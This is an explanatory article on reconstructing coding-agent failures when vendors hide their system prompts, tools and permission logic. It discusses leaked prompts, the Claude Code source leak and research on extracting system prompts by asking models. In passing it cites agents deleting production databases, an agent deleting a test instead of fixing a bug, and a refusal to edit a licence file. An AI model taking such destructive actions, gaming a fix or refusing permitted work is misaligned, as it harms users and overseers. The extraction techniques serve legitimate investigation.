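# Reproducing coding-agent failures when the vendor's prompts, tools and permission rules are hidden

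## What a coding agent adds to a model, and what it means to reproduce a failure

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads the files of a project, edits them, runs commands and reports back to the user. Cursor, Claude Code and Replit Agent are commercial examples. The model inside such a product only produces text. The rest comes from the scaffold, which is everything the product puts around the model: prompts, tools, permission logic, context handling and settings. (Many sources say "harness" instead. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, from the company that makes both Claude Code and the Claude models inside it, uses that word for the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's context.)

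Users of commercial coding agents can see only part of the scaffold. This matters mainly when someone outside the company wants to find out why an agent did damage, as in the database deletions at Replit and PocketOS, or why a product that worked well last month seems to work badly now. To reproduce the failure, an outsider needs to know the original conditions, and the model's name identifies only a small part of them.

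### The loop

OpenAI's Codex CLI is the easiest coding agent to inspect because its client is open source. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works. The scaffold adds material to the user's message and sends both to the model. If the model returns ordinary text, the loop ends and the text appears on the user's screen. If it returns a tool call, a structured request for the scaffold to do something such as run a command, the loop continues. The scaffold's permission logic determines whether the call runs, waits for the user's approval or is refused. The scaffold then appends the outcome to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns text without a tool call.

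Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." So when an agent deletes a folder, the model has requested the deletion and some code has carried it out. An explanation of the failure has to account for both steps.

When a tool call is refused, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. Permission rules therefore affect what the model reads next as well as what happens to the user's machine, so rerunning a session with looser rules than the original also changes the conversation.

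(The vendors count "turns" differently, by the way. For Bolin a turn runs from the user's message to the final answer, while Anthropic counts every round trip to the model. A complaint that something went wrong "on turn three" means little until one knows whose turns they are.)

### One request, field by field

In an invented example, a user opens a terminal in the code directory of a small web shop and types "test_discount fails, please fix it". The scaffold then builds its first request, and the user's sentence is one item in it.

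The request specifies a model. Anthropic notes that if a developer building on Claude Code's loop doesn't choose one, the default depends on the login method and subscription. Two people with the same software can therefore start on different models. In Codex, each model has its own base instructions, so switching models also switches the prompt unless the user has set their own instruction file.

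Those base instructions are Codex's system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions, which go to the model ahead of the user's messages. Anyone can read them because they ship with the client. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server then assembles the final prompt, which includes a system message whose content the server controls. The open client code doesn't contain that message. Anthropic's server also assembles part of the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, when a request includes tools, the server builds another system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and any system prompt the caller supplied. Anthropic shows the template for this but leaves a placeholder where the formatting instructions go. Even someone who records every byte that leaves their machine therefore doesn't have the exact text the model received.

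The scaffold next adds tool definitions, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists the parameters. For the web shop, one might define a tool named `run_command` that takes a single string. The model receives the definition and later the result, but never the code that produces it. Someone rebuilding a scaffold can therefore copy a definition and write their own code for the tool, as long as it returns the same results. This doesn't help with tools that run on the vendor's servers, such as web search.

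The message history holds the user messages, model replies, tool calls and results so far. Codex sends all of it again with each request, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before, so the last request in a short session contains all the earlier ones. When the history nears the limit of what the model can take in, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. In Codex, that version includes an encrypted item that only OpenAI's server can open. The model's reasoning from earlier steps is also encrypted, so only a summary is readable. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) singles out the reasoning chain as especially important because it often shows intent before any action does.

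Injected text is text the scaffold adds to the conversation that the user didn't type. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts a description of the sandbox and the approval rules, any project instructions it finds, and the current directory and shell. Claude Code keeps adding text during the session, such as a note when a file the model read earlier has changed on disk. Anthropic tells users that if Claude follows a rule they didn't write, the rule may have come from this added text.

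Last, the effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, it affects everything the model writes, and the model makes fewer tool calls at lower effort. If a request to Anthropic's API omits the setting, Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort and Claude Opus 5 at high effort, so a developer who relies on the default and switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 also lowers the effort. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises raising the effort, rather than picking a more capable model, when Claude skips a file, doesn't run the tests or gives up on a refactor partway. A user could easily report any of these as a fault of the model.

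### What the user sees and what the model receives

Here is how the web-shop session might go. The example is invented, but the split between the columns follows Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, which marks each item in a Claude Code session as shown, shown in one line, or invisible.

| Step | On the user's screen | Sent to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The session opens | An empty input box | Nothing yet; the scaffold has the system prompt, tool definitions, project rules and saved notes ready |
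| The user asks for the fix | "test_discount fails, please fix it" | All of that material, then the same sentence |
| The agent runs the test | "Running tests", one failure | The full output, including the line "expected 90, got 110" |
| The agent opens the pricing code | "Read pricing.py" and a notice that a rule loaded | The whole file and the text of the rule |
| The agent edits the file | The changed line | Confirmation of the edit, plus a note from a formatter that ran afterwards |
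| The agent runs the test again | "Running tests", one pass | The full output |
| The agent finishes | "Fixed the sign in the discount formula" | Nothing more until the user writes again, and then the whole exchange |

Anthropic's version of the list gives representative sizes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user's prompt is 45 tokens long. The items that load before it total about 7,850 tokens, and none of them appears in the terminal. The real total is probably higher, because the list has no separate entry for the built-in tool definitions.

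More than half of this, 4,200 tokens, is the system prompt. Another 2,120 tokens come from instruction files that the user or their team wrote, and 680 from notes that Claude saved in earlier sessions, which the user can open and edit. An outsider can get all of these files and notes if the user cooperates. Users leave them out of failure reports because they forget they are there.

### Published, leaked and undisclosed parts

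For the parts that do belong to the vendor, it matters how a copy got out, if one did.

A published copy comes from the vendor itself. Zed's jokingly titled *Leaked Prompts* prints the system prompt of the agent in the Zed code editor, taken from the editor's open-source code. The prompt is a template, with blanks for the operating system, the date, the model's name and the project's rules, and with whole passages that appear only under certain conditions. For example, if no tools are available, a statement that the model cannot touch the user's system replaces the long instructions on tool use and code changes. Anyone using a published prompt to reproduce a failure therefore still has to work out how the blanks were filled and which conditions held in the session that failed.

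A leaked copy is a prompt, tool definition or source file that someone obtained even though the vendor didn't intend to release it. It may be accurate, but the vendor hasn't vouched for it, and it may come from a different version of the agent than the one that failed.

A component is undisclosed if outsiders have no copy of it. Source code is undisclosed for much of the coding-agent market. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the code of 13 open-source coding agents. It had to leave out Cursor and Windsurf because their scaffold code isn't open to inspection, and Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program with no published source repository.

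These labels apply to components. Codex combines published instructions with a system message stored on OpenAI's server, so an investigator learns little from calling the whole product "open" or "closed".

### What a report leaves open

Suppose the web-shop user posts a complaint: "Claude Code with Opus 5.5 deleted my test instead of fixing the bug." It names the product and the model but leaves out most of what someone would need to reproduce the failure, including the version of Claude Code, the effort setting, the permission mode, the connected tools, the project's instruction files and how long the session had been running. The version alone can matter a lot. Anthropic says that from version 2.1.283 on, interactive terminal sessions start by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. In earlier versions, only certain subscription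 plans started that way. Two people who both truthfully report "Claude Code with Opus 5.5, default settings" could therefore have had different safeguards between the model and their files.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared the recorded sessions of three agents that ran on different models. Rombaut objects that nobody can tell from such data whether a difference in behaviour comes from the scaffold or the model. That seems right, and a failure reported by a user is even harder to trace to one or the other, because the report usually describes one session of one agent with nothing to compare it to.

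*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says an investigator would want activity logs (including the system prompt), system documentation and access, and information about the tools. Developers and the companies that deploy agents hold much of this information, which the people who file reports often lack. Collecting it isn't trivial even if everyone cooperates. In benchmark tests, for example, the material an agent receives is spread across the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* points out.

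### Four grades of reproduction

People use "reproduce" for several activities that support quite different conclusions.

Replaying a recorded trace means stepping through the messages, tool calls, results and settings of the original session without calling the model again. A replay gives the best evidence of what happened and can show which component was at fault. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compared agents on several benchmarks, found a major bug this way in a scaffold for one benchmark, TAU-Bench, and dropped that scaffold from the analysis. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, so its users often have most of a trace without knowing it. A replay can't show how often the failure would recur or whether a different prompt would have prevented it.

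Rerunning the same product build means installing the version from the report, restoring the project to its earlier state and giving the same instruction. The investigator doesn't need to know the hidden prompt, because the product supplies it. If the failure recurs, the product as shipped can produce it from that starting point. The rerun doesn't identify the cause, because the investigator hasn't varied anything. Installing the same build also holds constant only what runs on the user's machine, and the vendor can change a server-side system message or tool without releasing a new client. Restoring the project's earlier state can also be hard. Claude Code can undo its file edits, for example, but it can't restore a remote database.

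Rerunning in a reconstruction means using a scaffold that the outsider has rebuilt from published or leaked parts, with guesses for the rest. The investigator controls the fields of the request, so they can remove one component or one line and measure what changes, which the finished product rarely allows. Researchers call this an ablation. If the failure appears with a certain line in the prompt and disappears without it, the line matters in the reconstruction. Whether it also matters in the product depends on how similar the two are, and outsiders can't compare the undisclosed parts.

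Prompting the bare model means sending it the user's words without a scaffold. Without tools, the model can only answer in text, so it can't delete anything, though it may propose a command that would. If it proposes the same destructive command the agent ran, the vendor's prompt wasn't necessary to produce it. If it doesn't, we learn very little about the product, where the model would also have had thousands of tokens of instructions and a list of tools.

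Everything here except the replay involves sampling. The model picks each token partly at random, so the same request can return a different tool call, which changes everything after it. A single rerun can therefore show that a failure is possible under those conditions, but it can't show that the failure is common or refute a report of it.

There are many options between a bare model and a full reconstruction of the vendor's agent. The scaffolds in Rombaut's comparison range from Aider, which gives the model no tools and leaves navigation to the user, to Moatless Tools, which gives it 37. Rombaut also includes mini-swe-agent as a deliberately minimal baseline. Running the model in a scaffold that small gives an outsider an agent that can act and whose code anyone can read, though it will still be a poor substitute for Cursor.

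## How outsiders obtain hidden prompts, and what each kind of copy proves

OpenAI publishes the instructions for Codex, so anyone rebuilding its scaffold can use the official text. For most other commercial agents, outsiders get the text from installed program files, recordings of the requests their own machines send, source code that a vendor shipped by mistake, or a model's answer when someone asks for its instructions. Most people see such copies second-hand, in a collection on GitHub, and can't tell how the collector got them.

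How an outsider obtained a copy limits what the copy can prove. It can contain genuine text, written by the vendor's staff, that the product never sends to a model or sends only for some users. To explain a failure, an investigator needs evidence that the model received the text in the session that failed, and hardly any copy provides that by itself.

### Text in the installed program

An agent that runs on the user's machine often stores its prompts in its program files, where much of the text is readable. A copy taken from these files has the vendor's exact wording but doesn't show how the program uses the text.

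In February 2025 a prompt was circulating online that supposedly came from Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, made by a company then called Codeium. Simon Willison reports in *Leaked Windsurf prompt* that he installed the editor, searched one of its program files for the word "cancer" and found the text. It describes the model as an expert coder who desperately needs money for its mother's cancer treatment. According to the prompt, Codeium has generously let the model pretend to be an AI that helps with coding, after killing its predecessor for not checking its own work, and will pay it a billion dollars if it finishes the task without unnecessary changes.

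Willison seems to have assumed that Windsurf used the prompt. He wrote that this style had been popular a couple of years earlier and wondered whether Codeium had tests showing newer models still needed it. Andy Zhang, a Windsurf engineer, replied that the text was "purely for r&d and isn't used for cascade or anything production". (Cascade is Windsurf's agent.) Willison added the reply to his post.

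He couldn't have learned this from the file. He posted the raw search result in *Windsurf prompt* under his GitHub name, simonw, and the cancer text appears there between long, unrelated search patterns. Instructions for summarising a plan and a sentence about a file called users.py are nearby. No label marks any of this as text for a model, let alone for the model users were talking to.

Outsiders have only Zhang's word that no user's model received the prompt. His account is plausible, and we would expect to find the file whether or not it is true. A recorded request from the production agent containing the text would have been evidence against him. Without one, somebody who added the cancer prompt to a reconstruction of Windsurf and measured a large effect on the model's behaviour might have learned nothing about Windsurf itself.

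Claude Code's program files contain far more prompt text. The company Piebald runs a script on each release and publishes what it finds. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* lists 515 texts for version 2.1.186, released on 22 June 2026, with a token count for each. Ten days earlier, Piebald had raised the total from 350, an increase it attributes to better coverage of existing texts. Anyone who relied on the list that spring was therefore missing many texts and had no way to notice.

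Piebald guarantees that these are exactly the texts Claude Code uses. That seems fair for the wording, but no single request contains all of them. Claude Code includes large portions only in certain environments or configurations. Some texts go to separate agents, such as one that explores a code base. Two of the longest, at 7,776 and 8,875 tokens, instruct a model to act as a security monitor that judges the coding agent's actions. Others are reference manuals for Anthropic's API in various programming languages. An outsider who pasted the whole list into one system prompt would therefore build a different agent from any that people have used.

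The names of the texts don't help much either. The maintainer of another tracker of Claude Code's prompts warns, in a description listed on the open-source project index ecosyste.ms, that files can be near-duplicates and that names change between releases even when the content stays. A text that seems to be missing from a new version may still be there under another name.

### Requests recorded on the user's machine

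A recording of the request avoids the Windsurf problem because it contains only what was sent to the vendor's server. Mario Zechner's *cchistory* (2025) describes a website built on such recordings. For each version of Claude Code from 1.0.0 on, the site shows the system prompt, the tool definitions and the text that Claude Code adds to the user's first message. Visitors can compare any two versions line by line.

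Zechner considered reading the prompts straight out of the program files but decided against it, because the prompts there are full of blanks that the program fills in when it runs. A recording has the blanks filled and the conditions resolved. It also includes material that, Zechner notes, Claude Code's own session files omit: the system prompt, the tool definitions and all requests to Haiku, a smaller model that Claude Code used for side jobs. One of those jobs was to check whether a shell command had a second command hidden inside it. Even a complete session file therefore lacks the part of the exchange that bore on whether a command ran without approval.

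*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) counts 169 lines of system prompt and 851 lines of tool definitions in version 2.0. A copy of the system prompt alone therefore omits about five-sixths of the written instructions.

A recording still shows only what the agent sent from one machine. Version 1.0.0 of Claude Code put a list of the project's files into its prompt, so the prompt Zechner recorded for that version lists the contents of his temporary folder, including the Claude Code package he had just downloaded for the test. That list is easy to spot, but a passage that appeared because of his operating system or account would be harder to notice. He also recorded only one short exchange per version, so his recordings contain nothing that Claude Code adds later in a session.

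Recordings made on the user's side also omit anything the server adds. Zechner found that Claude refused to change a licence file from one open-source licence to another, even after Anthropic had shortened the line about malicious code that he blamed for other refusals. He guessed that something on the server caused this refusal. He may be right, but the model's training could also have caused it, and these recordings can't show which is responsible.

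Recordings also go out of date. In Zechner's comparison, which ends with version 1.0.67 in August 2025, the prompt includes the instruction "Assist with defensive security tasks only". A capture from 9 December 2025, *Claude Code System Prompt* (2025), instead has a line that also allows authorised security testing, hacking competitions and educational work. If a security tester complained in December that Claude Code had refused a job, an investigator with the August copy would find an instruction that seemed to explain the refusal but that Anthropic had already replaced.

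### The Claude Code source leak

On 31 March 2026, outsiders obtained source code for Claude Code, which is much more than a prompt. VentureBeat (2026) reports that version 2.1.88, which Anthropic distributed through the public package registry npm, included a 59.8-megabyte source map. A source map is a debugging file that links the compressed program back to the code its developers wrote. Chaofan Shou, an intern at Solayer Labs, posted a link to the files at 4:23 a.m. New York time. Within hours, copies of about 512,000 lines of code had spread across GitHub.

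Anthropic confirmed that the release had included "some internal source code". A spokesperson said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Anthropic also told Beatrice Nolan (2026), for *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, that nobody had bypassed the normal release safeguards, contrary to an outside security researcher's suggestion. According to Nolan, Anthropic had made a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025. Removing the files did little good this time, as *Inside Claude Code* reports that more than 40,000 copies had already been made on GitHub.

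(The accounts differ on details. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March, which may be a matter of time zones. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) counts roughly 163,000 lines in the same version, less than a third of the usual figure. The version number is a safer way to identify the code than its size.)

Source code helps with reconstructing a failure mainly because it shows which passages Claude Code could have included in the prompt, and under what conditions. A recorded request shows only the passages that one user's prompt contained. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes Claude Code's prompt as 12 to 15 named sections. Some stay fixed, while Claude Code recomputes others on every turn, such as those on the environment and saved memory. The study also counts 43 tools, of which Claude Code loads only a subset at the start,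 leaving the model to search for the rest. A recording of the first request would therefore lack the definitions of tools that the model could find and use later.

Source code also contains permission logic, which no copy of a prompt can supply. *Harness Engineering* finds three layers of it in Claude Code: fixed patterns that match certain tool calls, a language model that classifies risk, and a dialogue with the user. VentureBeat mentions more than 2,500 lines that only validate shell commands. In *Claude Code's Leak*, Edwin Ong and Vikati searched the source for company names and found over 120, built into six systems. For example, an exception in the permission logic lets the agent open some companies' documentation without the user pasting in an address.

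The leaked source code can sometimes rule out a suspected cause of a failure. It contains code that scans the user's messages for swear words and phrases such as "this sucks". A user who swore at Claude Code and then got bad work from it might suspect a connection. In Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, says the result of the scan doesn't change the model's behaviour or responses. He describes it as a measure of how many users are frustrated with each release. A copy of the prompt couldn't have shown this, because the scanning code is outside the prompt.

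### What the leaked source leaves open

The leaked files show what Claude Code could do at version 2.1.88, but not what it did for a given user, mainly because of feature flags. These are switches in the code that turn functions on or off, and the company can often set them from its own servers for some users and not others. VentureBeat reports that one flag, KAIROS, appears more than 150 times in the source. It belongs to a mode in which Claude Code would keep working in the background, but the presence of that code isn't evidence that anybody's agent was running it.

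*Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak* divides Claude Code into seven layers and estimates how much of each leaked and how much remains behind flags. It estimates that about 85 per cent of the main agent loop leaked and about 70 per cent of the tool system, with 17 unreleased tools in the remainder. These are one developer's estimates, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. But if even a tenth of the tool system depended on flags, an investigator would need a user's recorded request to know which tools that user's model had on 31 March.

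Developers who read the leaked code found branches that apply only to Anthropic's own staff, some of which change lines of the system prompt. Anthropic's build process strips these branches out of the version that the public installs, but they remain readable in the source map. The source can therefore contain prompt text that wasn't in the program users ran, so finding text there is even weaker evidence that users received it than it was for Windsurf.

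Comments in the code can also mislead. VentureBeat quotes internal notes that give a false-claims rate of 29 to 30 per cent for the eighth version of a model codenamed Capybara, up from 16.7 per cent for the fourth. It isn't clear which model the notes describe. VentureBeat takes Capybara to be a variant of Claude 4.6, but Nolan, who had seen a draft announcement from Anthropic, describes it as a new and larger class of model that the company hadn't yet released. If the notes describe an unreleased model, they can't explain problems users had, including any apparent decline in Claude Code in March 2026. Sources also disagree about the codename Fennec. VentureBeat treats its link to Opus 4.6 as confirmed, while Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* calls the link speculation.

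The leaked code also went out of date quickly. *Appendix E*, the version log of an online book about Claude Code, records that Anthropic stopped shipping source maps with version 2.1.89. The leaked version checked each shell command by parsing its grammatical structure, but by 2.1.91 Claude Code had gone back to matching text patterns, apparently because parsing was slow. If an outsider used the leaked code to work out why Claude Code let a harmful command through in May, for example, they would be studying a check that Anthropic had already replaced.

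### What a model recites about itself

The remaining route is to ask the model for its prompt. In principle, this has an advantage over all the others, because the model receives the final prompt, including anything the vendor's server added after the request left the user's machine. A faithful quotation would include those additions, which recordings miss.

Asking a model for its system prompt rarely produces a verbatim copy. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models in many different ways and sorted the results by quality. Only one model, Grok, gave text close enough to count as verbatim. Another 29 per cent described specific rules and priorities in some detail. The remaining 68 per cent gave a basic identity and general advice about being helpful and harmless, which is roughly what someone would write if asked to guess at a system prompt.

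Zheng and colleagues nevertheless report success with all 41 models, because they define success as consistency. They compared a model's answers to different questions and counted the prompt as recovered if the answers were similar enough in meaning. In a test with known prompts, consistency correlated strongly with similarity to the real text (0.94). But they acknowledge that where no public text exists for comparison, the score measures agreement between attempts rather than accuracy. A model can be consistent about something false. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one however the question was put.

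The researchers reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' APIs. The caller normally supplies the system prompt there, so some of these models may have had no hidden prompt to reveal. A model without one could still draw on its training to give a consistent, plausible description of how it behaves, and the consistency score wouldn't show that the prompt was missing.

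The results are more informative where the researchers had a reference text. They used a similarity score that compares the meaning of two texts and reaches 1 when they match. Grok's recitation scored 0.89 against the prompt that its developer, xAI, has published. Among coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI scored 0.87 and Codex CLI only 0.67. In a separate test, the researchers wrote their own prompts for four leading models, and the average score was 0.72. So a recitation is usually related to the real prompt, but a score for the whole text can't show whether it preserves the one line that made an agent delete a folder.

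Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* how badly similarity scores can mislead. They took an instruction telling an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events, and reversed it so that the agent must refuse to do either. On BERTScore, a standard measure, the reversed instruction scored 96.7 out of 100 against the original, while a version that kept the meaning but put it in tagged fields scored 86.5. The reversed instruction scored higher because it shared more words with the original. This error is especially serious in an investigation, because a single word separates "delete" from "never delete".

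Li and colleagues' main experiment tested 150 prompts, from about 100 tokens to over 4,000, on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Accuracy declined as the prompts became longer and more structured. It declined again when the researchers could see only the model's final answer and not its intermediate steps, as is common with commercial agents. Their best method recovered an average of 31 per cent of a prompt's key terms, compared with 17 per cent for asking directly. Newer models may do better, but Claude Code's system prompt, at 4,200 tokens in Anthropic's own example, would be among the longest and hardest prompts in this test.

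A recovered prompt can get a perfect score on key terms and still contain invented instructions. One of the prompts describes a bot that controls warehouse stock. The best recovered version contains every key term and gets the three tools and the order of steps right, but it also tells the bot to consider supplier reliability, seasonality, quality control and regulatory compliance, none of which is in the original. These additions don't lower the score because it counts only what the copy recovered. A reader who had only the copy would have no reason to doubt the invented duties, since they fit the job.

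### Community collections

Most people who quote a hidden prompt took it from a collection. The best known is x1xhlol's *System Prompts and Models of AI Tools*, a GitHub repository that covers 28 named products, including Cursor, Claude Code, Replit, Windsurf and Devin, along with some open-source agents. According to its front page, it contains over 30,000 lines of material. For many of these products, it is the first search result.

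The repository is much weaker on provenance. The index ecosyste.ms dates it to 5 March 2025 and preserves an early introduction, in which the owner writes that he "managed to get" the prompts of v0, Manus and Cursor but doesn't explain how. He had first claimed to have a big part of them, then crossed that out and wrote "FULL". He doesn't explain on the later front page either. There he announces that new prompts appear first in a Discord chat group, and advertises a service that checks AI start-ups for leaked prompts, disclosing that the company is his. He therefore has a commercial interest in leaks looking common and complete, though this doesn't make the copies false.

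One version of the repository's front page gives 19 October 2025 as the latest update for the whole collection. A blog post by Augment Code, a vendor whose prompt is in the repository, mentions a change as recent as 7 July 2026. Neither date applies to any particular prompt. A separate documentation page, *AI System Prompts Collection*, advertises "the latest prompt versions" without giving version numbers or sources.

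Cursor's entries come closest to being tied to specific product versions. Some of the file names contain numbers such as v1.0 and v1.2, which look like product versions, and others contain dates. *Cursor Agent System Prompt* reprints parts of the file dated 3 September 2025, in which the agent is "powered by GPT-5". The date is useful, but it could be the day somebody captured or uploaded the text, and it doesn't identify a build of the editor.

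For Claude Code, the front page gives no version, but an outsider can often work it out by comparing the text with the version histories that Zechner and Piebald keep. Replit's version is the hardest of the three to identify. In one listing of the repository, its entry is a file called "Prompt.txt", with no date or version, and because Replit Agent works mainly on Replit's servers, outsiders can't download old releases to compare. The file may well be genuine, but it can't be evidence of the prompt Replit's agent was using on the day it deleted a database.

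Some collections are easier to date. O'Reilly recommends one by Ásgeir Thor Johnson because readers can follow each change in the repository's history. The history shows when a text was uploaded, which is the latest it could have been written.

Researchers also use these collections. Li and colleagues took some of their longest prompts from three of them, including Johnson's and x1xhlol's. It didn't matter for their work whether any vendor had used these prompts, because they gave the texts to GPT-4o themselves and knew what the model had received. A prompt's appearance in a paper therefore doesn't show that a vendor used it.

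### Checking a copy

One way to check a copy of a hidden prompt is to compare it with another copy. *Cursor Agent System Prompt (March 2025)*, a GitHub post by sshh12, and *Cursor Agent mode System Prompt* both reproduce Cursor's agent prompt from around spring 2025. Their openings match word for word, down to the phrase "powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet". But nothing shows that the two copies are independent, and if one person copied from the other, they count as only one source.

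The third copy, *Cursor Prompt* (2025), comes from a different collection. It begins similarly but then turns into a list of principles, such as handling errors gracefully and protecting user data. It reads like a model's paraphrase and resembles the vague self-descriptions that make up most of Zheng and colleagues' results. Of the three, it's the one to leave out of a reconstruction. Some differences don't count against a copy, though. In his March 2025 introduction, x1xhlol describes his Cursor prompt as based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor probably fills in the model's name, so two genuine copies from the same month could name different models.

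Agreement between copies is stronger evidence when they were obtained by different methods, because each method has different faults. Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Code about the instructions of its Explore agent, which searches code without changing it, and compared the answer with the text that Piebald had extracted from the program files. The similarity was 0.94, and both versions forbid the agent to create, modify or delete files. The program files give the exact wording, and Claude Code's answer is evidence that the text reached a model. The security rules that Zheng and colleagues got from Claude Code's main agent also match the recorded prompt of December 2025. Both allow authorised testing and hacking competitions, and both forbid destructive techniques and attacks on software supply chains. Zhang's denial would have been much harder to believe if someone had got Windsurf's production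 agent to describe its instructions and it had mentioned the mother's illness unprompted.

An investigator also needs to know which version of the product failed and which version the copy came from. If the copy has no version number, they have to match it to one that does. A copy from a nearby version may not be good enough. In April 2026 Piebald had recorded prompts for 157 versions of Claude Code since 2.0.14. Nine weeks later it had 216, almost one new version a day. Most releases probably leave most lines unchanged, as *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* found even for the step from 1.x to 2.0, but the line an investigator cares about may have changed.

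The last check is to compare the copy's length with the number of input tokens the model's API reports for each request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copied system prompt is 3,000 tokens long and a request with a one-word first message uses 18,000. If tool definitions account for 12,000 of the difference, the other 3,000 could be project instructions, saved notes, injected text and anything the server adds. Starting the session in an empty folder, without instruction files or notes, removes some of these. If thousands of tokens are still unaccounted for, the copy is incomplete.

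The comparison only works if the outsider counts tokens the way the model does and adds the cached and uncached tokens, which the API reports separately. Even then, an exact match is unlikely. Piebald estimates that the blanks in a single Claude Code text can shift its length by about 20 tokens in either direction. The check is therefore good at finding missing passages but no use for finding altered ones, since inserting words such as "must refuse to" into an instruction would change the count by less than that margin.

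## How the system prompt is assembled, and how single lines change behaviour

Even an accurate copy of a system prompt matches only some sessions. At the start of a session, coding agents assemble the prompt from pieces that depend on the model, the machine, the project and the user's settings.

### Building the prompt for one session

The Claude Code source that leaked in March 2026 shows in the most detail how a system prompt is assembled. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026) lists 29 components that the program can put into the prompt, one of which is only a caching marker that the model never receives. Eight components appear in every session, but five of them come in several versions. The other three are the same for everyone: ground rules on tools and permissions, an instruction to check with the user before actions that are hard to reverse, and a reminder to write down important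 tool results because the program may clear them later.

The other components depend on conditions like these:

| Condition | Effect on Claude Code's system prompt |
| --- | --- |
| The user has a custom output style that switches off the coding instructions | The section on coding disappears, including the rule against adding features nobody asked for |
| The project is a git repository (a folder with recorded version history) | The current branch, recent commits and uncommitted changes appear |
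| The user has connected outside tools that come with instructions | Those instructions appear, and the program recomputes them every turn |
| A "verification agent" is switched on | The model must get an independent check before it reports larger changes as finished |
| The user works at Anthropic | Word limits for replies appear, along with other text for staff |

If Claude Code made sprawling changes to a project, an investigator would want to know whether the user's output style had removed the rule against them. The git information in the prompt is recorded at the start of the conversation and doesn't update, so if the user switches branches in another window, the model has an outdated description of the project. To reproduce a failure caused by this, the investigator would have to recreate both the old snapshot and the project's later state.

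Codex's instructions for different models can conflict. Docs.rs' *lha 1.0.2* shows two entries from OpenAI's file, as copied into an offshoot of Codex that replaces the name "Codex" with "LHA". GPT-5.3-Codex is told that if it notices unexpected changes in the project while it works, it must "STOP IMMEDIATELY and ask the user how they would like to proceed". GPT-5.5 is told to assume that the changes came from the user or from generated output, work with them, and ask only if they make the task impossible. If the agent no longer stops to ask after an upgrade, the user might blame the new model even though it is following new instructions.

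According to a forum answer, *How does open code handle system prompts?*, the open-source agent OpenCode also changes its prompt depending on the model, with separate prompt files for OpenAI's models, Claude and Gemini, and another for the rest. Its prompt for OpenAI's models emphasises solving problems autonomously, while the one for Claude emphasises task lists and planning.

A reconstruction also has to put each text in the right place. OpenAI's API labels every message with a role and gives the most weight to system messages, followed by developer, user and assistant messages. Bolin explains that Codex sends its description of the permissions as a developer message and the project's rules as a user message. Claude Code handles project rules similarly. In a recorded session, *Claude Code Demystified* finds the contents of CLAUDE.md, the file where users write these rules, in the conversation,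 inside a "system-reminder" tag. Pasting everything into one system prompt might therefore give the project's rules more weight than they had in the product.

Codex also adds prompt text during a session. If the user changes the approval mode, Codex adds a new permissions message and leaves the old one in place, so the model's context contains both. In April 2026, Codex added a /goal command, which keeps the agent working until it judges a goal complete or runs out of its token budget. Willison (2026) notes that the feature seems to consist mainly of two prompts that Codex automatically injects at the end of a turn. An outsider who can't see those prompts might not understand why the agent keeps working.

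Vendors also rewrite the prompt itself. Willison reports in a later post that Claude Code's system prompt had recently shrunk by 80 per cent, partly because newer models do better without examples.

### The goblin lines in Codex

On 28 April 2026, Willison quoted a sentence from the instructions OpenAI publishes for GPT-5.5 in Codex: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The sentence then makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request. It appears twice, in the rules for final answers and in the rules for progress updates.

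The published prompt didn't explain its instruction about goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* considered whether the words in it might be planted markers for detecting attacks on the prompt, but thought this unlikely because they were all creatures. Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched the logs of his chats with agents that ran GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a different scaffold from Codex, and found that at least one had used "goblin" several times in a day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the instruction.

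The next day, OpenAI confirmed the habit in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) and published a command for users who wanted the goblins back. The command copies the GPT-5.5 instructions from a file that Codex keeps on the user's machine into a temporary file, leaving out every line that contains "goblins", and starts Codex with the copy as its instructions.

This is an unusually clean ablation. The user runs the real product, so the tools, the permission logic, the injected text and the system message on OpenAI's server are all still there. An outsider doesn't need to know what the hidden parts contain, because they are the same with and without the goblin lines. (This assumes that OpenAI doesn't change them between the two sessions, so it is sensible to alternate the two versions rather than run one this week and the other next week.)

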